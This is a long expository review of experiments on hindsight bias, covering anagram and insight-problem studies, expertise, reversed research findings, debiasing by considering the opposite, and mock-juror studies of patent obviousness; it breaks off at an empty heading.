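People dislike the idea that events depend on chance, and those with a stronger need for control or certainty show more hindsight bias. People also want to think well of themselves, which can increase or reduce the bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that the direction depends on whether people feel responsible. Spectators feel better about themselves if they say they knew what would happen, while people who had some control over a bad result feel better if they say nobody could have known.

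In a 1991 study by Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor, workers who had lost their jobs in a round of layoffs called the layoffs less foreseeable than did workers who had kept theirs or other members of the community. But Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after his 1999 election defeat than his opponents did. Believing that he never had a chance may have made the loss easier to bear. These results need not conflict, because calling a defeat inevitable is different from admitting that one should have foreseen it.

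The self-protection theory suggests that scientists who tried and failed to make a breakthrough will insist that the problem was hard, while onlookers will call it easy. Thomas Huxley did the opposite when he called himself stupid for missing natural selection. Mark Pezzo and Stephanie Pezzo's version of the theory allows for this, since it holds that people sometimes accept responsibility when their own role is too clear to ignore.

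### When people say they would never have guessed

Some results look less foreseeable after people learn them. Researchers call this reversed hindsight bias, and Pezzo explains it by distinguishing a person's initial surprise at an answer from the surprise that remains after they try to make sense of it. Initial surprise comes when the answer conflicts with what the person expected. If they can make sense of the answer, the surprise fades and the answer seems like something anyone could have worked out. If they can't, the surprise remains, and they conclude that they would never have known.

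In 2011, Dustin Calvillo and Dayna Gomes found that hindsight bias varied with how surprising an outcome was. They used traffic animations, some of which ended in a crash, and asked viewers who already knew the ending to judge when someone watching for the first time would see the crash coming. Viewers showed no bias for crashes that other people had rated as unsurprising. For moderately surprising crashes they showed the usual bias, expecting newcomers to notice sooner than they actually did, and for very surprising ones the bias reversed, so they expected newcomers to take longer than they did. Yopchick and Kim also reversed the bias by telling people that the Tutsi had won although the Hutu had better discipline.

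On this account, how obvious a breakthrough looks depends partly on how well its audience understands it. Readers should feel that they could have found László Lovász's one-paragraph proof, but not the far longer proof of Claude Berge's stronger conjecture, at least if they cannot follow the longer one. Neither reaction is strong evidence of how hard the work was.

### Judging anagrams

Anagrams are the laboratory task most like a chess problem, because the solution is unmistakable once someone sees it. "GTIDHNIHS", the title of a paper on them, is an anagram of "hindsight". Its nine letters can be arranged in 90,720 ways, but a reader who is given the word can confirm it in a few seconds.

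In *GTIDHNIHS*, Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001) compared people who saw the solutions to anagrams with people who had worked on the anagrams themselves, a condition they called "worksight". Those who only saw the solutions thought the anagrams were easier. In a second set of studies, all the people compared had seen the solutions, but some had also worked on the anagrams. Those who hadn't again rated them easier. So people who work on a puzzle keep some sense of its difficulty even after they see the solution.

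The comparison does not show which group was right, though, because people who have struggled with a puzzle may exaggerate its difficulty. Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby addressed this in a 1996 paper, *Adult Egocentrism*, by comparing people's judgments with how hard others found the same anagrams. People who had solved the anagrams themselves were better at predicting which ones others would find hard than people who had been shown the solutions with the anagrams. In another experiment, participants had already read some of the solution words in a list. They solved those anagrams faster and judged them easier for other people, who had never seen the list. They seem to have taken their own speed as a sign that the anagrams were easy, as the fluency account predicts.

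Tullis and Feder (2022) describe a similar pattern for general knowledge. People who know an answer predict that more of their peers will know it. This can be sound reasoning, since a fact that one person happens to know is more likely to be widely known. The reasoning fails when someone has just been told the answer.

Hom (2021), in *Perspective-taking and hindsight bias*, also used anagrams. The final analysis included 183 students in four groups of 44 to 48. They rated five anagrams of five letters each, such as "feukl" for "fluke", while imagining they had ten seconds to solve each one. One group saw no answers. The other three saw the answers and rated the anagrams for themselves or for Matthew, an imaginary student their age. In a second round, everyone rated the same anagrams for Matthew. The foreseeability score combines ratings of difficulty, obviousness and familiarity. All scores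 run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean easier.

| Group | Foreseeability, first round | Chance of solving, first round | Foreseeability, second round | Chance of solving, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers, rating for self | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.48 | 3.80 |
| Answers, told to ignore them, rating for self | 4.26 | 4.35 | 4.62 | 4.85 |
| Answers, not told to ignore them, rating for self | 4.12 | 4.22 | 4.40 | 4.63 |
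| Answers, told to ignore them, rating for Matthew | 4.08 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 4.54 |

Telling people to ignore the answers made no reliable difference, and they judged Matthew as generously as they judged themselves. Ratings also rose in the second round for all three groups that had the answers, but not for the group without them. Hom attributes the rise to familiarity from going through the answers again, and people encounter famous discoveries far more than twice.

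The foreseeability score probably overstates the effect, because one of its three parts is familiarity, and a person who sees only "feukl" has no word to find familiar. With the standard deviations Hom reports, the gap in this score between the first two groups in the first round gives a d of about 0.93, more than twice the average in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis. The rating of the chance of solving doesn't include familiarity, and for the same two groups it gives a d of about 0.40, almost exactly the average, although the differences on this measure in the first round were not statistically significant.

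### Insight and mathematics problems

Ash and Wiley (2008), in *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving*, came closer to a researcher's situation, because their participants first tried to solve the problems. Four were multistep mathematics problems of a familiar kind. The other four were insight problems, which are hard because the first impression is misleading. In the classic version of one, three full glasses stand in a row beside three empty ones, and the solver must make full and empty glasses alternate while moving only one. The solution is to pour the second glass into the fifth and put it back.

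Students first read each problem without solving it. They marked on a 7.3-centimeter line how likely they were to solve it within three minutes, and on similar lines how important each part of the problem would be. They then had three minutes to solve each problem. Afterwards, the researchers explained every solution step by step in the first experiment and explained none in the second. A week later, the students tried to reproduce their original marks.

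Fifty-one students completed the first experiment and 48 completed the second. The analysis covers only the 25 and 30 students, respectively, who had solved at least one problem of each type and failed at least one of each type. The table shows how far the remembered marks had moved, in centimeters. For the ratings of importance, a positive number means that students remembered understanding what mattered better than they actually had. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift.

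| Problems | Likelihood of solving, solutions explained | Likelihood of solving, no solutions | Importance of parts, solutions explained | Importance of parts, no solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, solved | +0.82* | +1.07* | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| Mathematics, not solved | +0.36 | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Insight, solved | +0.70* | +0.56* | +0.70* | +0.71* |
| Insight, not solved | +0.66* | −0.60* | −0.02 | −0.47* |

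The bottom row is the most relevant to breakthroughs. Students who failed an insight problem remembered having been more confident than they really were if they then saw the answer, and less confident if they never saw it. The two shifts differ by 1.26 centimeters, about 17 percent of the line. The size of this difference is uncertain because the shifts come from separate experiments with small samples, but seeing the solution explained seems to have made students think they could have found it themselves.

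The students who succeeded showed the bias without anyone telling them the answer. This is a reason to be cautious about discoverers' own accounts. A scientist who solved a problem may later wrongly recall having been confident from the start, or having seen at once which facts mattered.

The ratings of importance shifted significantly only for insight problems, where a solver has to see the problem differently. Someone who solved the glasses puzzle remembered noticing the fifth glass sooner than they had. The shifts were small for familiar mathematics problems, which need no such change. Ash and Wiley conclude that two processes are at work: people reconstruct their earlier confidence from how surprising the answer feels, and reconstruct what seemed important from their current understanding of the problem.

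An earlier experiment by Stephen Hoch and George Loewenstein appears to conflict with this. In 1989 they gave people three minutes on two insight problems and two problems that can be solved step by step. Everyone then estimated how many of their peers would solve each problem, but half saw the solutions first. Seeing the solutions made the insight problems look easier but the step-by-step problems look harder. Ash and Wiley call this an artifact, because the people who saw no solutions had already learned something from their own success or failure. That is a fair objection to treating them as a foresight group. The experiment still measures how seeing a solution changes the estimates of someone who has just tried the problem, which is a reasonable question to ask about rival researchers.

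Ash and Wiley's counts suggest why step-by-step problems might look harder. In their first experiment, 36 percent of attempts at mathematics problems ended in a wrong answer and 15 percent in no answer, compared with 29 and 26 percent for insight problems. People who fail a mathematics problem often think they have solved it, so they may not realize it was tricky until they see the solution.

### Whether expertise helps

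Experts might resist the bias because they can judge a problem well before they know the answer, which leaves less for hindsight to add. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) had 63 strong players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluate positions after a brief look. Skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their errors. No published experiment appears to have measured hindsight bias in chess players, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

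The two large meta-analyses disagree about whether experts show less hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that they do, while Guilbault and colleagues, who included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Individual studies are just as divided until they are grouped by design.

- Rob Gray and colleagues had baseball players swing real bats at a simulated ball, predict where it would land, see the result and then recall the prediction. Expert batters showed less bias than novices. This is a memory design.
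- *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players* (2013) used both designs. Players who knew more about poker showed less bias when they recalled their own judgments. When they had to say what they would have judged without the outcome, knowledge made no difference.
- Knoll and Arkes (2016), in *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias*, had people read an essay about baseball and then answer questions as if they had not read it. The more they already knew about baseball, the worse they did this.

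Knoll and Arkes found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which people ranked five topics by how well they knew them. Hindsight participants then saw questions with the answers and estimated whether they would have known them. Both the bias and the feeling of knowing the answer were stronger for topics they had ranked higher. In a third experiment, the researchers changed only how expert people believed they were, and neither the feeling nor the bias changed. They concluded that the feeling has to come from real knowledge.

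These results fit a suggestion by Roese and Vohs that expertise protects people's memory of their own predictions but makes new answers feel more familiar. The pattern comes from a handful of studies and may not hold up. If it does, it is a reason to be wary of expert opinion on past breakthroughs, since experts usually have no prediction to remember and have to imagine not knowing the answer. Roese and Vohs also argue that experts become less biased only where they get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. A biologist who calls natural selection obvious gets no feedback on that judgment.

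### Which explanations the puzzles support

Motivation alone does not easily explain the puzzle results, since Hom's participants rated the anagrams as easy for Matthew as for themselves, though they had no reason to flatter him. Fluency is a better explanation because it accounts for the effect of the word list and the rise in ratings on a second reading. Absorption and sensemaking best explain why solvers of insight problems misremembered which parts had seemed important. These processes can operate together, and Blank and colleagues concluded in their overview that no single theory covers all the findings.

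The claim that people *cannot* set an answer aside is less secure. Hom cites a 2019 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, who argued that people often choose to use the outcome because they think it will improve their judgments. In one of their studies, 73 percent of 393 participants believed that knowing the outcome helped them estimate other people's answers more accurately. Some of this apparent inability may therefore be a mistaken choice, which people could change if given a good enough reason to ignore the answer. The failure of simple instructions in Hom's experiment does not rule this out, because telling people to ignore an answer does not give them a reason to do so.

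Puzzles are a narrow test in other ways. Ash and Wiley told their students that every problem had a solution, but researchers have no such assurance. People solving the anagram "feukl" already know the word "fluke" and only have to find it, whereas Darwin's contemporaries had to accept an idea that most of them had never considered. People also lose very little by failing at a puzzle for three minutes, so these experiments barely test the motives of a scientist who spent ten years on the wrong approach.

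Puzzles are useful for measuring hindsight bias because psychologists can find out how hard they really are. A psychologist can give an anagram to a hundred new people and count how many solve it. The same test is impossible for natural selection, because nobody can find a hundred competent naturalists who have never heard of it.

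## Experiments on whether research results were predictable

Research findings are more like breakthroughs than anagrams are, because at one time nobody knew them. Most people have not heard of most findings, so psychologists can study them in the laboratory. They can also tell half of their participants that a study found the opposite of what it did, which they cannot do with the solution to a puzzle. If one group calls a finding obvious and another calls its opposite obvious, the feeling of obviousness is poor evidence about either.

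### Lazarsfeld and *The American Soldier*

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a large study of the attitudes of United States troops in the Second World War. He listed several of its findings, with a short explanation for each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, gives five of them in the essay *Hindsight Devalues Science*.

| Finding | Explanation |
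|---|---|
| Better educated soldiers had more trouble adjusting than less educated ones | Intellectuals are less prepared for the stress of battle |
| Southern soldiers coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands | Southerners are used to hot weather |
| White privates were more eager for promotion than Black privates | Years of oppression reduce ambition |
| Southern Black soldiers preferred Southern white officers to Northern ones | Southern officers had more experience with Black people |
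| Soldiers were more eager to go home during the fighting than after it ended | During the fighting their lives were in danger |

Lazarsfeld had reversed the findings, although the explanations are easy to accept. In the real study, soldiers were more eager to go home after the war than during it, and Black privates wanted promotion more than white privates did. These results are easy to explain too. Soldiers may not want to leave their friends during a war, for example, and may see no reason to stay once it is over. Lazarsfeld argued that readers would also have called the true list obvious if they had seen it first.

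The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. dismissed the soldier studies as "ponderous demonstrations" of common sense. Lazarsfeld's list is a good reply to that complaint, but it isn't an experiment, and nobody counted how many readers believed it. Some may have believed the false statements because a sociologist reported them from a large survey, which is reasonable and involves no claim to have known them beforehand. Lazarsfeld also chose the examples, and had no reason to include findings whose opposites would sound absurd. The item about heat is not a strict reversal. According to the textbook on which Yudkowsky based the essay, Southerners were no more likely than Northerners to adjust to the tropical climate, which is closer to no difference than to the opposite.

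### True findings and their opposites

In a 1983 experiment at Stanford University, Daphna Baratz showed college students pairs of supposed findings, one true and the other its opposite. One true finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students rated both versions as what they would have predicted.

N. L. Gage, a professor of education at Stanford, used such results to defend research on teaching against the charge that it only restates the obvious. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) quotes Gage's conclusion that people regard "almost any reasonable statement made about human behavior" as obvious. Gage also cited Joseph Meyer Rice's finding, from around 1900, that extra time for spelling lessons did not improve spelling, even though it seems certain that students who spend more time on a subject will learn more of it.

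Unlike Fischhoff's original method, reversing a finding can separate hindsight bias from real foreseeability. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to read either a true finding or its opposite, and 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second say they would have predicted what they read. The two groups should have held the same opinions beforehand, so the shares should add up to at most 100 percent, but they add up to 140. If hindsight inflated both shares equally, it added 20 points to each, and about 60 percent of people would really have predicted the true finding.

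So the sum of the two shares measures the bias, and the gap between them measures how predictable the finding was. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that hindsight inflates both shares equally. If some people had no opinion beforehand, the true sum would be lower than 100 and the bias would be larger than 20 points.

A 1995 study by L. Y.-S. Wong added explanations to this design, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Participants read descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods, each with either the actual result or the opposite result, and with or without an explanation of that result. They generally rated results as more obvious when an explanation came with them. Journalists and teachers seldom report a finding without an explanation, so their audiences probably find research more obvious than they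 would from the results alone.

The evidence above does not show how often people would have predicted results correctly, but a teaching essay from the Society for the Teaching of Psychology gives some figures. Students had to pick the real result of a study from three possibilities. Only 16 percent picked the finding that women who wore lipstick during a test scored higher, and 14 percent picked the finding that women make more eye contact with men they know are gay. Across five findings, an average of 19 percent of students chose correctly, and the highest figure was 25 percent. Random guessing would give 33 percent, so the students' intuitions misled them. This is probably because the teacher had picked surprising findings, and students would do better on a random sample of psychology. Still, a person who reads such a finding and thinks it obvious would very likely not have predicted it.

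### Slovic and Fischhoff's experimental surprises

In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff studied people's tendency to see research results as predictable once they know them. They worried about its effect on public support for science, because lay people judge research partly by whether its results surprise them and may conclude that a study with a predictable result was unnecessary.

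Slovic and Fischhoff described real experiments to their participants. In one, researchers injected blood from a rat that had just given birth into a virgin rat to see whether the virgin would then care for the pups. The hindsight group learned the result, while the foresight group considered possible results hypothetically. Both groups judged how surprising the result was and how likely further runs of the experiment were to repeat it.

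The question about further runs can measure hindsight bias even though seeing a result once is a good reason to expect it again. Someone who has no idea how reliable an effect is could reasonably give a positive result a 50 percent chance on the first run. After one positive result, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of another at 67 percent. But a foresight participant who *supposes* that the first run was positive should also say 67 percent, because both groups have the same evidence to reason from. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from knowing the result instead of imagining it.

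People who knew the results found them less surprising and more likely to recur. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Slovic and Fischhoff had these participants think about how the research could have turned out differently.

Munnich and colleagues' account implies that foresight participants in the first experiment considered both possible results, while hindsight participants considered only the one they knew. In the second experiment it was the other way round. A difference between the groups in the first experiment is therefore partly an effect of knowing the result and partly an effect of not having considered the alternative. Isolating the effect of knowing the result requires comparing groups from different experiments that considered the same number of results. On that comparison, the bias was smaller among people who had considered both results than among people who had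 considered one. Critics of a past breakthrough usually know the result and haven't considered the alternatives, so the combined effect may be more relevant to them.

Another weakness of the surprise ratings is that the two groups answer different questions. Foresight participants answer "How surprised would you be?" and hindsight participants answer "How surprised are you?" People may generally overestimate how surprised they would be. The question about further runs avoids this problem because both groups predict the same future events.

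### Modern tests

In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with 608 people and found the bias again, with an average d of 0.40. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the page on the 1977 paper in an online atlas of replications, counts this as a success and lists no other attempt. The list is incomplete, since Alexander Davis deposited another online replication of the first experiment, *The Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. Still, Chen and colleagues' sample was large, and their effect is close to the averages in the meta-analyses by Guilbault and colleagues and by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham.

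Chen and colleagues also tested for hindsight bias in people's judgments about how replicable hindsight bias is. This matters in practice because replications of Fischhoff's 1975 experiment have had mixed results. A reader who knows that one team succeeded and another failed can quickly find a reason for either result, such as the country or the sample size, and come to feel that it was predictable.

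Munnich and colleagues reached a different result. They asked whether learning a result makes other results harder to imagine, and whether an explanation makes this worse. Their participants read short journalistic descriptions of four published studies, about changing answers on a test, television and language delay in small children, font styles and learning, and age and memory. The researchers divided them into three groups:

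- The foresight group did not know the result. Its members explained why the actual result might have occurred, without learning that it was the actual one.
- The hindsight group read the result and explained it.
- A third group read both the result and a ready-made explanation.

Everyone then explained how the study could have come out differently and rated how hard this was to explain. After that, they rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how surprised they were by the actual result and how likely a repeat of the study was to give the same result.

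The first experiment used 112 online workers. The foresight group, who did not know the real results, was the most surprised by each of the four results, as the theory predicts, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The groups did not differ reliably in their predictions about a repeat. If anything, the foresight group found it hardest to imagine a different result, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

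The second experiment used 166 psychology students, and this time the pattern for surprise went the wrong way.

| Study | Average surprise, foresight group | Average surprise, group given result and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing test answers | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Television and language | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| Font style and learning | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| Age and memory | 1.48 | 1.67 |

Hindsight bias should have made the numbers in the last column lower, but all four are higher, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The students' predictions about a repeat differed reliably for only one study, the one about changing answers, where the hindsight group averaged 3.19 and the foresight group 2.64.

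The small samples explain part of this. An effect of d = 0.40 would reach significance in roughly 40 percent of comparisons with about 37 people per group, and in a little over half with about 55 per group. If the effect were as large as in Chen and colleagues' study, one would expect three or four of the eight tests of surprise in the two experiments to reach significance, but only one did. Chance could produce that result, especially because the same people rated all four studies, but together with the reversed pattern among the students it is evidence against an effect of that size under these conditions.

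Munnich and colleagues suggest that their procedure removed the bias. All participants explained a different result just before rating their surprise, which may have made them see that the study could have gone either way. Slovic and Fischhoff's result makes this plausible, although in their experiment thinking about alternatives only reduced the bias. Munnich and colleagues had no group that skipped the explanation, so they cannot tell whether their procedure removed a bias or there was little to remove.

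The procedure may also have affected the foresight group, whose members had just written an explanation of the actual result. Explaining a result can make people believe it. In a 1980 experiment that Munnich and colleagues cite, people explained data that seemed to show that risk-taking helped, or harmed, firefighters, and they kept believing the conclusion even after the researchers told them the data were fake. If explaining the result had the same effect on the foresight group, its judgments would have been closer to the hindsight group's, and a real bias would have been harder to detect.

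The researchers planned to test their suggestion by repeating the study and asking each person about only one result. If the bias then appeared, explaining an alternative would be the likely reason it was absent before. Until someone runs this test, the two experiments are modest evidence that hindsight bias about research results is fragile, and weaker evidence that explaining the opposite result removes it.

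### Explaining the opposite

Fischhoff (1976) had recommended something similar before the 1977 paper appeared. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* reported three experiments with about 320 people and general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. On 19 of 25 questions in the first experiment, people shown the answers claimed they would have done better than people not shown them actually did. Neither urging participants to think harder nor telling them about the bias and how to avoid it helped. Fischhoff's best advice was to ask, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", but he had no evidence at the time that this worked.

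Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, later tested the strategy on related biases, in people evaluating evidence about social issues and people forming impressions of someone's personality. In both cases it reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair and unbiased did. Most people believe they are already fair, but they can check whether they have considered the opposite.

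Imagining alternatives has to be easy, though, because the fluency effect that Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found with reasons for an outcome also applies to alternatives. Coming up with two thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently made a different ending seem more likely, but coming up with ten made it seem less likely. A critic who tries hard to imagine how a discovery could have failed may come away more convinced that it was inevitable.

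In 2004 Edward Hirt and colleagues found a similar limit with basketball. Among people who enjoy thinking hard, imagining another strong team winning a division reduced bias more than imagining a weak team winning. The benefit carried over to their judgments about football and television comedies, so it may come from a general habit of considering alternatives.

A different approach is to restore the point of view people had before they knew the answer. Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, examined two ways to do this, one at the time of the original judgment and one when people look back on it. E. C. Poulton's 1994 chapter *Hindsight Bias* reports that giving a reason for a forecast when making it can help people remember it better and show less bias. Asking for a reason when they recall the forecast can also help, as can warning them that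 they will have to give one.

The closest substitute for a forecast of someone else's breakthrough is what the scientists wrote before they succeeded, such as notebooks, letters and grant applications. These can show which alternatives seemed reasonable at the time, so the critic does not have to invent them.

Fischhoff's question can also be useful on its own. For example, would mathematicians in 1971 have believed someone who announced a counterexample to Claude Berge's first conjecture about perfect graphs? Ray Fulkerson, who knew the problem as well as anyone, had reportedly come to think that one existed. So the theorem's truth was not obvious to the person in the best position to see it, even though it seems natural after reading László Lovász's proof.

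These examples are more encouraging than the findings of Guilbault and colleagues, who found no average benefit from debiasing, though their average mixed different procedures. In the experiments on research results, the most successful method has been to have people explain how the opposite result could have occurred. This reduced the bias in one set of experiments and may have removed it in another.

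### Whether hindsight makes people undervalue science

Yudkowsky argues that hindsight bias leads readers to systematically underestimate how surprising scientific findings are. He considers this unfair to researchers, whose discoveries seem like things everyone already knew, but he thinks the effect on readers is worse. Readers who absorb every finding as something they expected never notice when one contradicts what they really believed, so they have no reason to correct the belief. He recommends a conscious effort "to be shocked enough".

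A rough calculation shows how much surprise hindsight bias could remove. Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by its probability, so an event with a 50 percent chance carries 1 bit and one with a 25 percent chance carries 2. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. The table applies that doubling to results of different likelihoods.

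| True probability beforehand | Probability after the odds double | Surprise before | Surprise after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 0.15 bits | 0.08 bits | 49% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits | 42% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bits | 37% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 3.32 bits | 2.46 bits | 26% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 6.64 bits | 5.66 bits | 15% |

Doubling the odds of a result removes at most one bit of its surprise. An ordinary finding that could have gone either way loses a large part of its surprise, so Yudkowsky's complaint holds there, but a result that people would have given a 1 percent chance keeps most of it. The calculation probably understates the loss for unlikely results, because Fischhoff found that the proportional increase tended to be larger for them. Still, doubling the odds would not make a result with a 1 percent chance look obvious, so it cannot fully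 explain why a truly unexpected breakthrough looks obvious today. Decades of teaching, and concepts that did not exist at the time, may explain the rest.

Other parts of the argument go further than the evidence. Yudkowsky writes that the feeling of having expected the findings of social science is "all hindsight", but some findings really are predictable. Experiments with reversed findings can't show otherwise unless people find the true version and its opposite equally obvious. These experiments also don't measure whether people who find research obvious read less of it or want to spend less on it. That is plausible, and Slovic and Fischhoff worried about it too, but they didn't test it.

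Research can also be valuable without being surprising. A study that settles a question with two plausible answers is useful even to people who guessed correctly, because they did not know their guess was right. Rice's spelling study would have been worth doing even if extra lessons had worked.

### From small findings to breakthroughs

Almost all these experiments used modest findings about psychology, education or everyday behavior, which probably makes the feeling of obviousness easier to produce. Everyone knows many explanations for human behavior, and many of them contradict each other, so a reader can explain why educated soldiers adjusted badly as quickly as why they adjusted well. Most people have no such explanations for particle physics. Yudkowsky suggests that people who know physics or neurology underestimate the surprises in those fields in the same way. That fits Knoll and Arkes's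 finding that the bias is stronger for topics people know well, but they tested topics like baseball, and nobody has shown the effect in professional physicists.

The participants were also mostly students and online workers, who, unlike the people who usually judge breakthroughs, knew little about the research and had nothing at stake. Munnich and colleagues suspect that advanced students and researchers would find it harder to explain results that contradict what they have come to accept. They add that such people might be right to treat a surprising result as an outlier, since they know of many earlier studies. An expert's sense that a result was expected therefore reflects both knowledge and bias, and these experiments cannot separate the two.

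The warning about explanations does carry over to breakthroughs. The history of a breakthrough is usually a long, well-made explanation, and its persuasiveness is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result.

The size of the effect carries over less well, because the experiments tested only one part of a discovery. Participants read a question that someone else had thought of and that had only a few possible answers. Many real discoveries include a question like this, such as whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and a psychologist could reverse the answer and see how many people find the reversed version obvious. But the question of which molecule to try has thousands of possible answers and no opposite, so nobody can test it this way. Inventions mostly involve this second kind of question. To measure hindsight bias about them, researchers have to describe the earlier devices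 to people who have not seen the new one and ask how likely an ordinary engineer was to come up with it.

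## Experiments on whether inventions were obvious

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for twenty years, which raises prices and limits how others can use the idea. Other people would soon make an obvious invention even without the reward of a patent, so an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. This is an imagined competent practitioner who knows all the prior art (everything publicly known before the invention).

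Judges and jurors who decide whether an invention was obvious already know the invention. The law professor Gregory Mandel ran the first experiment on how much that knowledge affects such decisions and reported it in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006).

### The baseball and the fishing lure

Mandel used two inventions from real patent lawsuits. One was a baseball marked with the finger positions for various pitches, so that players could learn to pitch without individual coaching. The other was a fishing lure with salt in its plastic, which gave it a salty taste. In a later article, *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), Mandel explains that he chose inventions mock jurors could easily understand, so that he would not have to teach them much about the skills of people in the field.

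*Not So Obvious after All* (2012), a critique by Glynn Lunney and Christian Johnson, describes an experiment on law students. The students read roughly one page on the relevant prior art and the problem the inventor was working on. The foresight group said whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. The hindsight group read the same page plus a sentence revealing the invention.

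Unlike Fischhoff's participants, Mandel's foresight group had no list of possible answers to choose from, which is closer to the position of people before a breakthrough. In this group, 24 percent thought a solution to the baseball problem would have been obvious, compared with 76 percent of the hindsight group. For the lure, the figures were 23 percent and 59 percent.

Mandel (2007), in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, reported a second study with two versions of a scenario, only one of which included prior art with an explicit suggestion to combine existing elements. The table gives the results of both studies. The figures for the 2007 paper come from 271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006).

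| Scenario | Obvious, foresight group | Obvious, hindsight group | Difference in points | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball, 2006 | 24% | 76% | 52 | 1.27 |
| Salty lure, 2006 | 23% | 59% | 36 | 0.87 |
| 2007, no suggestion in the prior art | 42% | 71% | 29 | 0.67 |
| 2007, explicit suggestion in the prior art | 49% | 85% | 36 | 0.98 |

The last column converts yes-or-no answers to d with a standard formula, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds, multiplied by √3/π. For the baseball, the odds of a "yes" rose from about 0.32 to about 3.2, a ratio of 10, which gives a d of 1.27. All four values are well above the average of 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues. One likely reason is that the hindsight group was told a solution that the foresight group would have had to think of, not just which of several listed outcomes had occurred.

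The percentages are less stable than they appear in the table. In 2016 Mandel combined the baseball results of the two studies, which he called identical, and reported totals of 34 percent in foresight and 71 percent in hindsight. If the 2007 version without a suggestion was the repeat, the foresight figure rose from 24 to 42 percent between two runs of the same experiment. Mandel also reported 54 percent for the lure in hindsight, while Lunney and Johnson reported 59.

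These differences affect one of Mandel's main claims, that the bias is larger for inventions than for other legal judgments. The studies he cites on negligence, punitive damages and civil rights cases found shifts of 24 to 34 points. The first baseball result is far above that range, but his combined figures give shifts of 37 points for the baseball and 31 for the lure. The bias may be somewhat larger for inventions, but most of the evidence for a large difference comes from one scenario.

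A small classroom test gave similar results. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2006 post on the patent law blog Patently-O, describes a Boston University seminar in which some students read a problem and others also read its solution. Those who knew the solution were more likely to call it obvious, but the class was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The students had just been assigned Mandel's work on hindsight bias and knew it was the day's topic.

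### Warnings and legal tests

American courts often try to prevent hindsight bias by telling jurors to avoid it. In the 2006 study, Mandel gave some participants a warning based on real model jury instructions, and it made no significant difference. He concluded that evidence of secondary considerations, meaning outside signs that an invention was not obvious, does not cure the bias either. Participants who called an invention obvious in hindsight were more confident than the foresight group, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

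A warning against hindsight bias had already failed in an experiment on negligence. In *Determining Liability in Hindsight* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should take precautions to protect riverside property from flooding, and asked others, who knew that a flood had happened, whether the city should have taken them. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but a majority of the second found the city negligent. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 57.7 percent of jurors who did not receive the warning held the city liable, compared with 56 percent of those who did.

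Another kind of warning did help in a commercial case. Mock jurors showed much less bias after the defense lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who criticize the players' decisions the day after the game. But researchers could not reproduce this effect in a case about obviousness, according to 271 Patent Blog.

Judges usually instruct jurors at the end of a trial, when they have known about the invention for days. If people absorb an answer as soon as they learn it, as Fischhoff proposed, a warning about hindsight at that point comes too late. Nobody appears to have tested an earlier warning in experiments on inventions.

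Mandel's 2007 study also tested two legal rules. The first, which the US Supreme Court was then reviewing, treated a combination of existing elements as obvious only if something in the prior art had suggested combining them. Critics thought this rule protected obvious inventions, while supporters thought it protected inventors from hindsight. Mock jurors who received the rule called the inventions obvious about as often as those who did not, so Mandel found no sign of either effect. The second, an older framework that has jurors settle several questions of fact before they judge obviousness, made no significant difference either.

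Warnings and rules may still have a small benefit that these experiments could easily have missed. But Mandel's groups were large enough to show the basic effect clearly, with less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of a gap that large by chance. With groups of similar size, he would probably have noticed a remedy that removed most of the bias.

The suggestion in the prior art raised the share of people who called a solution obvious by 14 percentage points in the hindsight group, who knew the invention, and by 7 in the foresight group, who did not. This difference could be due to chance, but Fischhoff's participants also gave more weight to facts that fitted the outcome they had read.

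### Judging before the invention is revealed

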